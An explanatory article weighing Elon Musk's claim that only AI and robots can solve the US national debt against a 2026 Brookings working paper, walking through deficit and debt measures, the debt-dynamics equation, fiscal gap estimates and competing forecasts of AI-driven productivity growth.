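# Can AI solve the US debt? Elon Musk's claim and the Brookings paper that disputes it

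## Musk's claim, the Brookings paper and the budget terms they share

Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, has argued since 2025 that only artificial intelligence and robots can solve the US national debt. The reasoning is that machines able to do much of the economy's work would make the country rich enough to carry its debts. On July 1, 2026, the Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington, published a study of a similar idea, that a surge in productivity from AI could repair the federal budget. In *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026) conclude that such a surge could help a great deal but would probably not be enough, partly because AI would also bring the government new costs.

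Musk says that only AI can solve the debt, while the economists say that AI alone is unlikely to solve it. Both could be true, since a country might need the growth from AI and still fall short with it. Musk mostly takes for granted that the debt will stop being much of a problem once AI and robots arrive at scale, and this is where the economists disagree with him.

### What Musk has said

On November 30, 2025, the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath released a podcast episode in which Musk said that AI and robotics are "pretty much the only thing that's going to solve the U.S. debt crisis." According to *Elon Musk says only AI and robotics can solve the ‘insanely high’* (Pringle, 2025), Musk complained that interest on the debt already exceeded the military budget. He also said that a jump in output would probably bring deflation, a general fall in prices. Earlier in 2025, Musk had tried to cut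 government spending as leader of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) in the Trump administration. He then fell out with the White House, partly over a budget law that he thought undermined DOGE's work.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, the president of the payments company Stripe, interviewed Musk on February 5, 2026. They asked why he had pushed so hard for spending cuts if technology was going to lift growth and ease the debt. Musk replied that waste and fraud had worried him. He also said, as Fortune reported two days later, that he had hoped DOGE would slow the build-up of debt and buy time for AI and robots. Without AI and robots, he said, "We are 1,000% going to go bankrupt as a country."

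By October 2026 Musk had given up on spending cuts. *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit* (Allen, 2026), published on October 17, three and a half months after the Brookings paper, contains extracts from an interview with his biographer, Walter Isaacson, for a podcast series due to start on October 20. "We're not gonna solve it by trying to save our way there," Musk told Isaacson. DOGE had convinced him that nobody could close the deficit from within the government, because almost no one in the presidency, Congress or the courts wants to spend less. He allowed that cuts might work if the president made them his main goal. The word "only" in this version of his claim therefore depends on a judgment about what Washington is willing to do, and a reader could accept the budget arithmetic but doubt the political forecast.

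Musk has repeated the claim at least twice since. At Tesla's annual shareholder meeting in Austin on December 3, 2026, he put the yearly deficit at $2 trillion and again compared interest payments with defense spending, according to *Маск* (2026), a report in the Russian business daily Kommersant. He then said Tesla's purpose was to reach a future of abundance faster. Tesla is developing humanoid robots, so his claim that only robots can rescue the country from its debts also implies that such robots will be worth a great deal.

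Three days later, Musk put the claim more starkly in another interview: "The only solution to not going bankrupt is superintelligence robots." Welch (2026) reported in *Elon Musk Claims Only 'Superintelligence Robots' Can Prevent 'Total Societal Collapse'* that Musk warned the alternative was a collapse of society in the United States and other countries. Superintelligence usually means AI that surpasses people at practically all intellectual work. This is a more demanding condition than the one Musk set in November 2025, when he spoke only of AI and robotics at very large scale, and it makes his claim harder to test against any economic boom on record.

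Musk also varies the problem that AI is supposed to solve. He has named the debt crisis, the national debt, the deficit and bankruptcy, more or less interchangeably. These are different things with different figures, and a boom large enough to fix one could leave another unchanged.

### The Brookings paper

Ben Harris is a vice president of Brookings and directs its economic studies program. William Overcash also works at Brookings. Neil Mehrotra is an assistant vice president and policy advisor at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, one of the US central bank's twelve regional banks. Mehrotra's job there is why Bove (2026), in *AI’s $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*, could describe the study as the work of Brookings and Fed economists. The study is not a Federal Reserve position, and the economists state that their opinions are their own. Brookings also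 takes no institutional view on what it publishes.

The study is a working paper, which economists usually circulate before a journal accepts the research. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation, which campaigns for lower federal debt, paid for the study and would presumably welcome its finding that Congress will face hard choices even with growth. The foundation's interest is a reason to examine the paper's assumptions closely, just as Tesla's robot business is a reason to examine Musk's, but it doesn't make the finding wrong.

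Harris and colleagues built a model of the economy and the federal budget and ran it over ten years, to 2036. What they feed into it is a productivity shock, meaning a lasting rise in productivity growth above what forecasters had expected. Some of the effects are familiar from earlier booms: GDP (gross domestic product, the value of everything the country produces in a year) goes up, and interest rates tend to go up with it. Other effects would be peculiar to AI, such as people living longer or leaving the workforce. The economists separate the two kinds by running four scenarios:

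- a conventional shock, which is a broad productivity boom without the side effects peculiar to AI;
- a labor-disrupting shock, in which the boom also upsets the job market;
- a health-focused shock, in which AI also lowers mortality;
- a composite scenario, which combines the other three.

The Brookings paper's main result is that a once-in-a-generation productivity shock could cut the annual deficit from roughly 6 percent of GDP to 2 percent. Five side effects of AI could then offset more than half of that reduction: more retirees drawing benefits, more displaced workers on income support, a shift of income from wages to more lightly taxed capital, higher interest rates on the debt, and an AI arms race that raises defense spending.

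The paper also finds that GDP growth affects the deficit far more than any other variable in its model. This matters for Musk's claim because someone who expects AI to produce much faster growth than a once-in-a-generation boom could accept how the model works and still reject its conclusion.

Brookings' summary of the paper does not mention Musk. A journalist, Pringle (2026), made the connection in *Elon Musk says AI is the only way to fix*, a report for Fortune on July 2, 2026, the day after the paper appeared. Pringle compared Musk's remark on the Kamath podcast with the new research. Bove covered the paper for Fortune the same day and left Musk out. The passages Pringle quotes are about techno-optimists in general. In the conventional scenario, the economists write, "the techno-optimists are validated," and they then explain why AI might not follow that scenario. It is fair to test Musk's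 claim against their results because it is an unusually strong form of the techno-optimists' argument. But the economists were testing a general hope about AI, and nothing in the summary suggests that they chose their scenarios with superintelligent robots in mind.

### Deficit and primary deficit

The deficit is the amount by which the federal government's spending in a year, including interest, exceeds its revenue. In fiscal 2026, which ended on September 30, the government collected $5.40 trillion and spent $7.40 trillion, or about $1.37 for every dollar of revenue, according to Reuters' *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). The deficit was $1.99 trillion (the revenue and spending figures are rounded), so Musk's round number of $2 trillion is accurate. It was $217 billion more than in fiscal 2025 and the largest in five years.

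Economists usually express the deficit as a share of GDP, because a large economy can carry more borrowing than a small one. *US starts 2027 fiscal year with record October budget deficit* (Lawder, 2026) reports that the fiscal 2026 deficit was 6.2 percent of GDP, up from 5.8 percent a year earlier. The dollar figure and the percentage imply a GDP of about $32 trillion, so one percent of GDP is now worth roughly $320 billion. This helps convert the Brookings results into dollars, though each percentage point will be worth more by 2036 because the economy will be larger.

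One month's deficit is a poor guide to the full year's. The Treasury reported a deficit of $404 billion for October 2026, the first month of the fiscal year. That was a record for October, and twelve such months would add up to almost $5 trillion. But some November benefit payments went out in October. Lawder puts the deficit at $285 billion after adjusting for this, which is still $94 billion more than a year before.

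The primary deficit is what the government spends on everything except interest, such as pensions, health care and the military, minus what it collects in revenue. When revenue exceeds that spending, the primary deficit is negative and the government has a primary surplus. Economists separate out interest because it is mostly the cost of past borrowing, while the primary deficit reflects current taxes and programs.

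The primary deficit excludes net interest, which Fortune put at about $1 trillion a year in February. Subtracting that from the $1.99 trillion deficit leaves a primary deficit of, by a rough estimate, $1 trillion, or 3 percent of GDP. The $1.36 trillion of debt service that Reuters reports for fiscal 2026 is gross interest, which includes what the Treasury credits to the government's own trust funds. Subtracting gross interest instead would make the primary deficit look more than a third smaller.

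So about half of what the government now borrows goes to pay interest on earlier borrowing. Musk is also right that interest exceeds military spending. Rainey (2026), in *Budget Deficit Tops $400 Billion in First Month of New Fiscal Year*, reported that Maya MacGuineas listed this among the milestones of fiscal 2026. MacGuineas leads the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which advocates smaller deficits.

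In the Brookings paper's conventional scenario, the primary deficit turns negative, meaning that taxes more than cover the government's programs. Interest payments still leave an overall deficit of about 2 percent of GDP.

### Gross debt, debt held by the public and the debt ratio

The debt is the total accumulated from past annual deficits, so cutting the deficit, even by half, makes the debt grow more slowly but doesn't shrink it.

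In most headlines and in general use, "the national debt" means gross debt. It was $40.05 trillion on August 18, 2026, according to Kommersant, about twice the $19.95 trillion of January 2017. It was $38.5 trillion when Musk spoke to Patel and Collison in February 2026.

Part of this is money the government owes itself. In years when Social Security, the public pension program, took in more than it paid out, the Treasury borrowed the surplus and gave the program's trust fund government bonds in exchange. Gross debt includes those bonds, while debt held by the public counts only what the government owes to outside lenders, such as banks, pension funds, foreign governments and private savers. Economists mostly prefer this second measure because the Treasury has to sell that debt on financial markets, where lenders can demand higher interest.

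Debt held by the public was $30.3 trillion at the end of fiscal 2025, according to *U.S. Treasury*, a press release from the American Action Forum, a Washington policy group. The debt ratio is this debt divided by a year's GDP. It was an estimated 98 percent in the press release and 99 percent in the official figure, from the U.S. Treasury's *Executive Summary to the FY 2025 Financial Report of the U.S. Government* (2026). The debt rose above a year's GDP during fiscal 2026, another of the milestones MacGuineas listed, and the ratio is now just above 100 percent.

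Gross debt of $40 trillion would be about 125 percent of a $32 trillion GDP. Headlines give gross debt, but economists' ratios leave out the debt held by the trust funds, which is somewhat under $8 trillion, so the two don't match.

Musk's argument depends more on the ratio of debt to GDP than on the dollar total. The ratio can fall while the debt keeps rising, if GDP grows faster than the debt. This is one way faster growth from AI could help, even if the government repays none of the $40 trillion.

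### The CBO baseline

Any improvement AI makes to the budget has to be measured against something, usually the baseline of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the nonpartisan agency that supplies Congress with budget estimates. The baseline is CBO's projection of revenue, spending and debt if current law stays in place.

In the baseline, the deficit grows from $1.9 trillion in fiscal 2026 to $3.1 trillion in 2036. *马斯克反思白宫往事 称美债问题只能靠AI和机器人解决* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news service 财联社, cites the same figures alongside Musk's October remarks. The debt ratio rises from 101 percent in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056, about two and a half percentage points a year.

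CBO's baseline differs from a forecast in that it does not try to predict which laws Congress will pass or the courts will strike down. The 2026 deficit was somewhat higher than projected, in a year when the Treasury refunded $145 billion in tariffs after the Supreme Court ruled against a large part of them. Longer projections depend even more on their assumptions. The Treasury's own 75-year projection, which assumes what it calls current policy, puts the debt ratio at 576 percent around the end of the century. Lenders would very likely refuse to finance this borrowing long before then, so the figure is best read as a measure of how far planned spending exceeds planned taxes.

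Harris and colleagues describe the problem using the baseline's debt ratio of 175 percent in 2056, but their model stops in 2036. A smaller deficit in 2036 would certainly slow the ratio's rise, but the Brookings paper can't settle whether the ratio would then level off or keep rising. That depends on growth, interest rates and spending over the following two decades.

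## What solving the debt would mean, and whether AI is the only way

To "solve" the debt could mean four different things. Roughly from hardest to easiest, they are:

- paying off the debt, so that the government owes outside lenders nothing;
- balancing the budget, so that the debt stops growing in dollars;
- making the debt ratio fall, so that the debt shrinks relative to the economy, whatever happens to the dollar total;
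- stopping the debt ratio from rising.

Hardly anyone proposes paying off the debt. CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) projects that debt held by the public will reach $32.1 trillion at the end of fiscal 2026. To repay that over thirty years, the government would need an average surplus of more than $1 trillion a year, and it now runs a deficit of about $2 trillion. Many economists wouldn't want it to try because, as Pringle noted when reporting Musk's remarks to Kamath, the bond market depends on governments having some debt.

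A government can meet one of the other goals and miss another in the same year. Suppose that debt and GDP both start at 100. If GDP grows to 105 and the government runs a deficit of 3, the debt rises to 103 but the debt ratio falls to 98 percent. If the government instead balances its budget while GDP shrinks to 97, as it might in a deep recession, the debt stays at 100 but the ratio rises to 103 percent.

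The last time the United States had a debt this large relative to GDP, it reduced the ratio without paying off the debt. Auerbach and Gale (2026), in *An Update on the Federal Budget Outlook*, put the earlier peak at 106 percent of GDP, in the 1940s. Primary surpluses, low interest rates and economic growth then helped bring the ratio down quickly, but the government now runs a primary deficit.

Musk has not specified which of the four he means. He described a fairly modest outcome to Kamath, a future in which "the debt is a smaller problem than it is," which best fits a falling or stable ratio. His warnings of bankruptcy are harder to match to any of the four. In *Why the National Debt Matters More Than It Used To*, a June 2026 report from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, Bobby Kogan and Jared Bernstein see no risk that the government will be unable to pay its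 creditors, unless Congress refuses to raise the legal limit on borrowing. They warn instead that investors will demand higher interest and that Congress will then cut programs in a hurry.

### The debt equation

Next year's debt ratio depends on this year's ratio, the interest rate on the debt, the growth of GDP and the primary deficit. Interest makes the existing debt larger, growth makes it smaller relative to the economy, and the primary deficit adds new debt on top:

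```
next year's ratio = d × (1 + i) / (1 + g) + p
```

Here d is this year's debt ratio, i is the average interest rate the government pays, and p is next year's primary deficit as a share of GDP. The GDP growth rate, g, is nominal, so it includes inflation.

The equation also gives the largest deficit the government can run without raising the ratio. Interest plus the primary deficit equals the total deficit, so next year's ratio is also d / (1 + g) plus the total deficit as a share of GDP. The ratio stays at d when the total deficit exactly replaces what growth took away:

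```
stabilizing deficit = d − d / (1 + g) = g × d / (1 + g)
```

If debt equals 100 percent of GDP and nominal growth is 4 percent, a deficit of about 3.8 percent of GDP keeps the debt ratio steady. For example, a $32 trillion economy would grow by $1.28 trillion, and a $32 trillion debt could grow by the same amount without changing the ratio. The actual deficit is well above that level, at 6.2 percent of GDP. CBO's debt projections imply nominal growth close to 4 percent, averaging about 3.9 percent a year to 2036.

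Faster growth raises the permissible deficit almost one for one. The table starts from a debt ratio of 100 percent and keeps the actual deficit at 6.2 percent of GDP.

| Nominal growth | Deficit that holds the ratio steady (% of GDP) | Change in the ratio in one year (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0 | +4.2 |
| 4% | 3.8 | +2.4 |
| 5% | 4.8 | +1.4 |
| 6% | 5.7 | +0.5 |
| 8% | 7.4 | −1.2 |
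| 10% | 9.1 | −2.9 |

The ratio stops rising at nominal growth of about 6.6 percent, or real growth (growth after inflation) of about 4.5 percent if inflation is 2 percent. The government would still run a large deficit, adding about $2 trillion to the debt each year. This calculation leaves out how a boom would change the deficit by bringing in more tax and probably by raising interest rates.

### Bessent's case for growing out of the debt

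Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent makes a milder version of Musk's argument. In August 2026, when gross debt reached $40 trillion, he told CNBC that there was nothing magic about the number and that the country could grow its way out, according to *Trump now plans to grow his way out of $40 trillion debt* (Pringle, 2026). President Trump told reporters much the same. *Can We “Grow Our Way” Out of Debt?* (Steil and Schuster, 2026) quotes Bessent as saying that "with 3% growth, we grow our way out of this." At a meeting of the Group of 20 large economies, he went further and called growth the only way out, according to Rebecca Patterson in the Council on Foreign Relations' September podcast episode *Can AI Help the U.S. ‘Grow’ Its Way Out of Debt?*

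Three percent real growth with 2 percent inflation gives nominal growth of about 5.1 percent. At the present deficit, the ratio of debt to GDP would still rise by 1.4 points a year. The economist Justin Wolfers reaches a similar conclusion in *Can America Grow Its Way Out of Debt?* (2026), using inflation-adjusted growth and interest rates. He shows that when debt is about equal to GDP, real growth has to exceed the real interest rate by the size of the primary deficit, about 3 percent of GDP, to keep the ratio from rising. Patterson assumed a smaller primary deficit of 2.6 percent and a real interest rate of 1.4 percent, so growth would have to be 4 percent, double its present rate, every year for a decade. Her guest, Natasha Sarin of the Yale Budget Lab, a research center that analyzes federal policy, also thought it would take growth of 4 percent or more.

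But Steil and Schuster, who call Bessent's complacency dangerous, find that 3 percent growth would roughly stabilize the debt-to-GDP ratio. The most likely reason for the disagreement is tax revenue. If real growth were 3 percent instead of the 1.8 percent in CBO's baseline, GDP in 2036 would be about 12 percent larger, and the baseline's $56 trillion of debt would be 107 percent of GDP instead of 120 percent. Extra tax revenue from the larger economy could plausibly bring the ratio back to around 100 percent. Patterson's calculation leaves out this revenue because it keeps the primary deficit fixed.

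So Bessent's figure is defensible if growing out of the debt means stopping the debt ratio from rising, and if Congress saves the extra revenue. Congress might not save it. Steil and Schuster point to Trump's proposal to send every adult $5,000, which would add $1.3 trillion to the deficit. They also doubt the growth forecast, since annual growth has reached 3 percent in only five calendar years since 2000 and has averaged 1.8 percent so far in Trump's second term. Even with a stable ratio, they expect interest costs to keep rising and leave less money for other spending.

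Kent Smetters, who directs the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a budget forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, told Pringle that people who hope to grow out of debt have the causality backwards, because a country deals with its debt in order to help growth. Government borrowing uses savings that could have gone into private investment. In a 2025 CBO projection cited in the Center for American Progress report, real income per person grows by 47 percent over thirty years if the debt ratio rises, and by 52 percent if the ratio is held stable.

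That loss is real, but fairly small compared with the growth that remains. It is also a stronger objection to a government that simply assumes faster growth than to Musk's claim. If AI raised productivity, it would do so for reasons largely unrelated to the budget, and the debt would only slightly reduce the gain.

### Why the interest rate matters more at high debt

The yearly change in the debt ratio can be written as:

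```
change in ratio = d × (i − g) / (1 + g) + p
```

This equation multiplies the gap between the interest rate and the growth rate by the debt ratio. An interest rate one point above the growth rate adds about half a point to the ratio each year when debt is 50 percent of GDP, and about 1.7 points when debt is 175 percent.

If the interest rate on the debt equals the economy's growth rate, the government only needs a primary balance to keep the debt-to-GDP ratio steady, and can pay all its interest with new borrowing. If growth is higher, it can run a primary deficit indefinitely. If interest is higher, it needs a primary surplus. For more than a decade after the 2008 financial crisis, interest rates were well below the growth rate, which made large debts look cheap.

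CBO no longer expects this to last. Auerbach and Gale report that in the February 2026 baseline, the average interest rate passes the growth rate in 2031 and exceeds it by 0.63 percentage points in 2056. A year earlier, CBO had expected the interest rate to pass the growth rate in 2046. With debt at 175 percent of GDP, a gap of 0.63 points adds about 1.1 points to the debt-to-GDP ratio every year, before counting any primary deficit.

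Debt can also widen the gap by raising interest rates. CBO's model assumes that each percentage-point increase in the ratio of debt to GDP raises long-term rates by 0.02 points. CBO projects that debt will rise from about 100 to 120 percent of GDP by 2036, which would add 0.4 points to rates. Kogan and Bernstein warn of a spiral in which debt raises interest, which adds to the debt, and each year of delay makes the spiral harder to stop.

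The same multiplication would work in Musk's favor if AI pushed growth well above the interest rate. With debt at 100 percent of GDP, a growth rate two points above the interest rate lowers the ratio by almost two points a year, twice as much as with debt at 50 percent. But keeping interest rates low would not be enough on its own. Auerbach and Gale calculate that even if the average interest rate stayed at its 2027 level, the debt ratio would climb to 152 percent by 2056.

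### Musk's deflation forecast

Musk also told Kamath that output could be growing faster than the money supply within three years, or by late 2028. He argued that prices would then fall, interest rates would go to zero, and the debt would matter less.

Falling prices normally make a debt harder to repay. Most Treasury bonds pay a fixed number of dollars, but when prices fall, the government has to raise those dollars from taxes on incomes and sales that are smaller in dollar terms than they would have been. In the debt equation, deflation reduces g, the nominal growth rate, which combines real growth with the change in prices.

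If real growth is 3 percent and prices fall by 2 percent a year, nominal growth is 1.03 × 0.98 − 1, or 0.9 percent. The government could then run a deficit of only about 0.9 percent of GDP without raising the debt-to-GDP ratio, and the present deficit would raise it by more than 5 points a year. With the same real growth and 2 percent inflation, the ratio would rise by 1.4 points a year.

Musk could reply that he expects output to rise much faster than prices fall. If real growth were 10 percent and prices fell by 3 percent, nominal growth would be 1.10 × 0.97 − 1, or 6.7 percent. The deficit that would keep the debt ratio stable would then be 6.3 percent of GDP, just above the actual deficit, so the ratio would stop rising. His forecast is therefore consistent, but only if growth is more than four times the 2.2 percent that CBO expected for 2026. Deflation would still be a hindrance, because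 the same 10 percent growth with 2 percent inflation would cut the ratio by almost 5 percentage points a year.

Zero interest rates would help a good deal, because the deficit would shrink to the primary deficit of about 3 percent of GDP. The debt ratio would then fall by about 3 points a year in the 10 percent case, but it would still rise by about 2 points a year in the 3 percent case. The deficit would also take years to shrink that far, because the government keeps paying the old rate on each fixed-rate bond until it matures.

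CBO's estimates are consistent with this. Auerbach and Gale report that if inflation and interest rates were both 0.1 percentage points higher than expected for ten years, the debt ratio would end up half a percentage point lower, because the gain in GDP would outweigh the extra interest. Lower inflation should therefore raise the ratio even if interest rates fell by the same amount, and an AI investment boom could well push interest rates up.

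It is also doubtful that AI would cause deflation. The Federal Reserve aims for 2 percent inflation and can cut interest rates or buy bonds when prices weaken, so policy partly determines the money supply. The economists and investors Pringle consulted mostly expect disinflation, in which prices rise more slowly but don't fall. That would be a milder form of the same problem. If inflation slowed from 3 percent to 1 percent, nominal growth would drop by two percentage points unless faster real growth made up the difference.

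### The size of the adjustment without AI

If Congress could stabilize the debt-to-GDP ratio with ordinary tax and spending laws, AI is not literally the only solution. Economists measure the change needed using the fiscal gap, which is the permanent tax increase or spending cut, as a share of GDP, that would bring the debt to a chosen level by a chosen year.

Auerbach and Gale estimate that holding debt at 99 percent of GDP in 2056 would take tax increases or spending cuts worth 2.33 percent of GDP every year from 2027, or about $707 billion in today's economy. To do this, Congress could raise all taxes by 14 percent or income taxes alone by 27 percent. It could instead cut all spending other than interest by 12 percent, or by 20 percent if it spared Social Security and Medicare, the health insurance program for older people.

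The answer depends on the target, the starting date and what Congress does in the meantime. The figures for "current policy" assume that Congress makes temporary tax cuts permanent and keeps government services at their present level.

| Target for 2056 | Current law, from 2027 | Current law, from 2032 | Current policy, from 2027 | Current policy, from 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt at 99% of GDP | 2.33% | 2.82% | 3.43% | 4.14% |
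| Debt at 150% of GDP | 0.77% | 0.93% | 1.87% | 2.26% |
| Net interest at 3.2% of GDP | 2.92% | 3.53% | 4.02% | 4.86% |

If the government waits five years for AI-driven growth that doesn't arrive, the adjustment it needs will be about a fifth larger. None of these estimates accounts for how higher taxes or lower spending would affect the economy.

With somewhat different assumptions about taxes and tariffs, Kogan and Bernstein put the gap at 2.6 percent of GDP, or roughly $840 billion a year. Closing it would require raising taxes by 15 percent or cutting program spending by 13 percent. If Congress did not cut the largest benefit programs, veterans' spending or defense, it would have to cut everything else by 57 percent. They also describe a much looser target from Auerbach and the economist Danny Yagan, a 95 percent chance that debt stays below 250 percent of GDP for a century. Meeting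 it would require savings of only 0.3 percent of GDP at first, rising to 1.7 percent by 2036.

Congress has found savings of this size before. Shuppy and Moller (2026), in *Democrats Have Options to Meet Fiscal Goals*, a memo for the center-left think tank Third Way, calculate that policymakers found savings worth 2.9 percent of GDP over the 1990s, in three laws. Policymakers were also lucky to have a stock market boom, faster productivity growth and lower defense spending after the Cold War. Repeating this would probably be harder without similar luck.

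There are many proposals for reducing the debt. Steil and Schuster list reforms worth about $250 billion a year, roughly a third of Auerbach and Gale's $707 billion. These include a value-added tax and slower growth in Social Security benefits for higher earners. Sarin estimates that the government fails to collect $700 billion a year in taxes owed, though no tax agency could collect all of it.

Shuppy and Moller aim to bring the deficit down to 3 percent of GDP within ten years. They estimate that this would take about $10 trillion in savings and hold the debt ratio near 100 percent. Restoring Social Security's finances would cover 57 percent of the gap, and repealing the parts of the 2025 budget law that mostly benefit wealthy households would cover 34 percent. They count on AI for 15 percent.

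### "Only" as a forecast about Congress

Measures other than AI could therefore stabilize the debt. Musk's argument from DOGE is closer to the claim that Congress and the president won't take them. Bove similarly says AI appeals as an escape hatch for a country without the political will to raise taxes or cut benefits.

Good evidence supports this pessimism. Auerbach and Yagan found that from 1984 to 2003, Congress responded to worsening deficit forecasts by passing laws that undid a significant share of the projected increase. Over the next twenty years, Congress stopped responding this way altogether, even as the debt grew. Kogan and Bernstein blame political incentives, since voters and donors notice a tax cut now, while the higher interest it causes comes later.

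DOGE is weaker evidence than Musk suggests. It worked mostly on the staff, contracts and grants of federal agencies. Much of that falls under what CBO calls nondefense discretionary spending, the programs outside the military that Congress funds each year. CBO put this spending at $996 billion for 2026, so closing a gap of $707 billion there would mean cutting about 70 percent of it. Most federal spending goes to benefits that continue automatically unless Congress changes the law, and DOGE could not change the law or raise taxes. Its failure shows how little an outsider can save within the executive branch, but not whether a tax increase or a reform of Social Security would work.

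Musk also attributes the failure to particular people. He named Senator Rand Paul as one of the few in power who want cuts. He told Isaacson that cutting waste makes enemies and that "President Trump likes to be liked," according to Stan (2026), in *Musk tells Isaacson only AI and robots can fix US debt*. That may be a fair account of 2025, but it is much less reliable as a forecast for the next thirty years, which will bring several other presidents.

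Congress may also face a deadline. CBO expects the Social Security trust fund for retirees to run out by 2032, after which the program could not legally pay full benefits from its own revenue. A similar shortfall forced a reform in 1983. Sarin hopes the next shortfall will force one too, but Congress could borrow to cover it, as CBO's baseline assumes. CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, is very optimistic that the country will avoid a debt crisis (Pringle, 2026, *The director of the Congressional Budget Office*). If he is wrong, a jump in interest rates could force Congress to act within a year or two, and more harshly than if it had started early.

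Even with AI, closing the gap would depend on Congress. Faster growth would close it only if lawmakers left most of the new revenue unspent, and Musk himself says almost none of them want to spend less.

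## How much faster AI might make the economy grow

Bessent's 3 percent real growth is 1.2 percentage points above the 1.8 percent in CBO's baseline, and the economists who doubt him think the country would need 4 percent or more. For growth alone to stop the debt ratio from rising, AI would have to add about 1 to just over 2 percentage points to annual growth for years. A few forecasters expect AI to reach the bottom of that range. Most expect less, and there is little evidence in the economic statistics so far that AI is raising growth.

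### Labor productivity and total factor productivity

Labor productivity is output per hour worked. It rises when workers get better technology or more equipment, or when a firm produces the same amount with fewer hours. Total factor productivity (TFP) is a narrower measure. Economists calculate its growth by subtracting from output growth the part that additional labor and capital can explain. The remainder includes better technology and organization, along with any measurement errors.

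A rise in TFP eventually produces a larger rise in GDP, because investment follows it. Suppose an economy makes $100 of goods a day, and AI allows the same workers with the same equipment to make $101. TFP has risen by 1 percent. Equipment now earns more than before, so firms buy more of it. If capital receives 40 percent of income, roughly its share in the United States, each 1 percent of extra capital adds about 0.4 percent to output. Capital grows by 1 percent to keep pace with output, which adds about 40 cents a day. It then grows a little more to keep pace with those 40 cents, which adds another 16 cents, and so on until output settles at about $101.67:

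```
GDP gain = TFP gain / (1 − capital share) = 1% / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.67%
```

This takes a long time, since firms have to finance and build the new capital. In the first scenario in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026), AI adds 0.5 percentage points to annual TFP growth in the nonfarm business sector, raising it from CBO's projected 1.1 percent to 1.6 percent. That sector is about 75 percent of the economy, so the direct effect on GDP growth is 0.38 points a year. Compounded, this would make GDP about 4 percent larger after ten years and 12 percent larger after thirty. Including the investment and other adjustments that follow, the gain is about 5 percent after ten years, 10 percent after twenty and 16 percent after thirty.

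An extra half a percentage point of business TFP growth adds roughly half a point to GDP growth. Raising GDP growth from 1.8 to 3 percent this way would require business TFP growth to more than double, to about 2.3 percent a year.

### The boom of 1995 to 2005 and the Brookings shock

The last American productivity boom ran from about 1995 to 2005, as businesses took up computers and the internet. Labor productivity grew almost 3 percent a year during the boom, according to the University of Chicago economist Chad Syverson, and only about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s. The libertarian magazine Reason (2026) puts growth during the boom at roughly one percentage point above the long-run trend. That gap is smaller than the gap with the 2010s because growth in the 2010s was weak by historical standards. Syverson estimates that earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the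 combustion engine, also raised productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points for a decade or two.

TFP accounted for only part of the boom. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* cites an estimate that TFP growth rose by 0.6 percentage points in the late 1990s, and heavy investment in computers presumably explains much of the rest. The workforce also grew faster then than CBO expects it to grow now. If AI added one percentage point to productivity growth and nothing else changed, GDP would grow by about 2.8 percent a year, just short of Bessent's figure.

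Harris and colleagues call the productivity shock in the Brookings paper "once-in-a-generation," which could easily describe the internet boom. But their summary doesn't give the growth rate they assumed or the historical episode they based it on, and neither do Bove's and Pringle's reports on the full paper. Bove mentions the 1990s, but as an example of what a boom can do for tax revenue, using earlier Brookings research.

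This is a serious gap because Harris and colleagues say GDP growth affects their results far more than any other input. A boom like that of the 1990s could cut the deficit by almost 5 percent of GDP if the budget responded strongly, and a much bigger boom could do the same with a weaker response. Someone who knows only the result can't tell which of these produced it, or whether the growth shock is larger or smaller than other economists forecast.

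### Why the forecasts differ tenfold

CBO's forecast is among the most cautious. Dynan and colleagues report that CBO assumes in its baseline that AI will add 0.1 points a year to TFP growth in nonfarm business over the coming decade. They calculate that this would make GDP about 1 percent larger after ten years. Because the baseline already includes this small gain, AI will bring debt below CBO's projection only if it adds more to growth than CBO assumes. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, points out that lower immigration helps keep CBO's overall growth forecast well below the 3 percent that the Trump administration expects.

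Several of the best-known estimates use a formula from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu:

```
TFP gain = share of GDP in tasks AI could do
         × share of those tasks worth automating
         × labor cost saved on each
         × labor's share of income from those tasks
```

In 2024, Acemoglu used this formula to estimate a gain of 0.07 points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used it that same year and got 0.68 points. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists their inputs side by side. The table also includes the inputs from Arnon's 2025 study for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*.

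| Input | Acemoglu | Arnon | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks AI could do | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | 23% | 50% |
| Labor cost saved | 27% | 25%, rising to 40% | 40% |
| Labor's share of income from those tasks | 53.5% | not given | 57% |
| TFP gain after about ten years | 0.66% | 1.5% | 6.8% |

Aghion and Bunel's first input is three times Acemoglu's, their second is about twice as large, and their third is one and a half times as large. Because the formula multiplies the inputs, these differences, none of them enormous, produce a result ten times as large.

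Some of the disagreement is about how to read the same data. Acemoglu and Arnon both rely on a study that sorted work tasks into five bands by how much of each task AI could perform. Acemoglu counts a task only if AI could do at least 90 percent of it. Arnon also counts tasks in the 50 to 90 percent band, which is the main reason the share of GDP Arnon counts is twice as large. Arnon's reading is closer to how the original study defined the bands.

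Arnon also projects when the gains would arrive, based on how quickly workplaces adopted personal computers, the internet and cloud computing. AI's contribution to annual TFP growth rises from 0.01 points in 2025 to a peak of about 0.2 points in 2032, then fades as firms run out of new tasks to automate. TFP and GDP are 1.5 percent higher by 2035 and 3.7 percent higher by 2075. On this view, AI makes the economy permanently larger but speeds up growth for only a couple of decades, which would help the debt ratio much less than a lasting increase in growth.

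There are good reasons to think this estimate is low. The cost savings come from studies of early tools. In one, people wrote 40 percent faster with ChatGPT-3.5, and in another, programmers worked 56 percent faster with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Current AI can do far more. The share of tasks worth automating should also rise as AI gets cheaper. Arnon acknowledges that the model leaves out new products and any effect of AI on innovation, though that effect could raise or lower growth.

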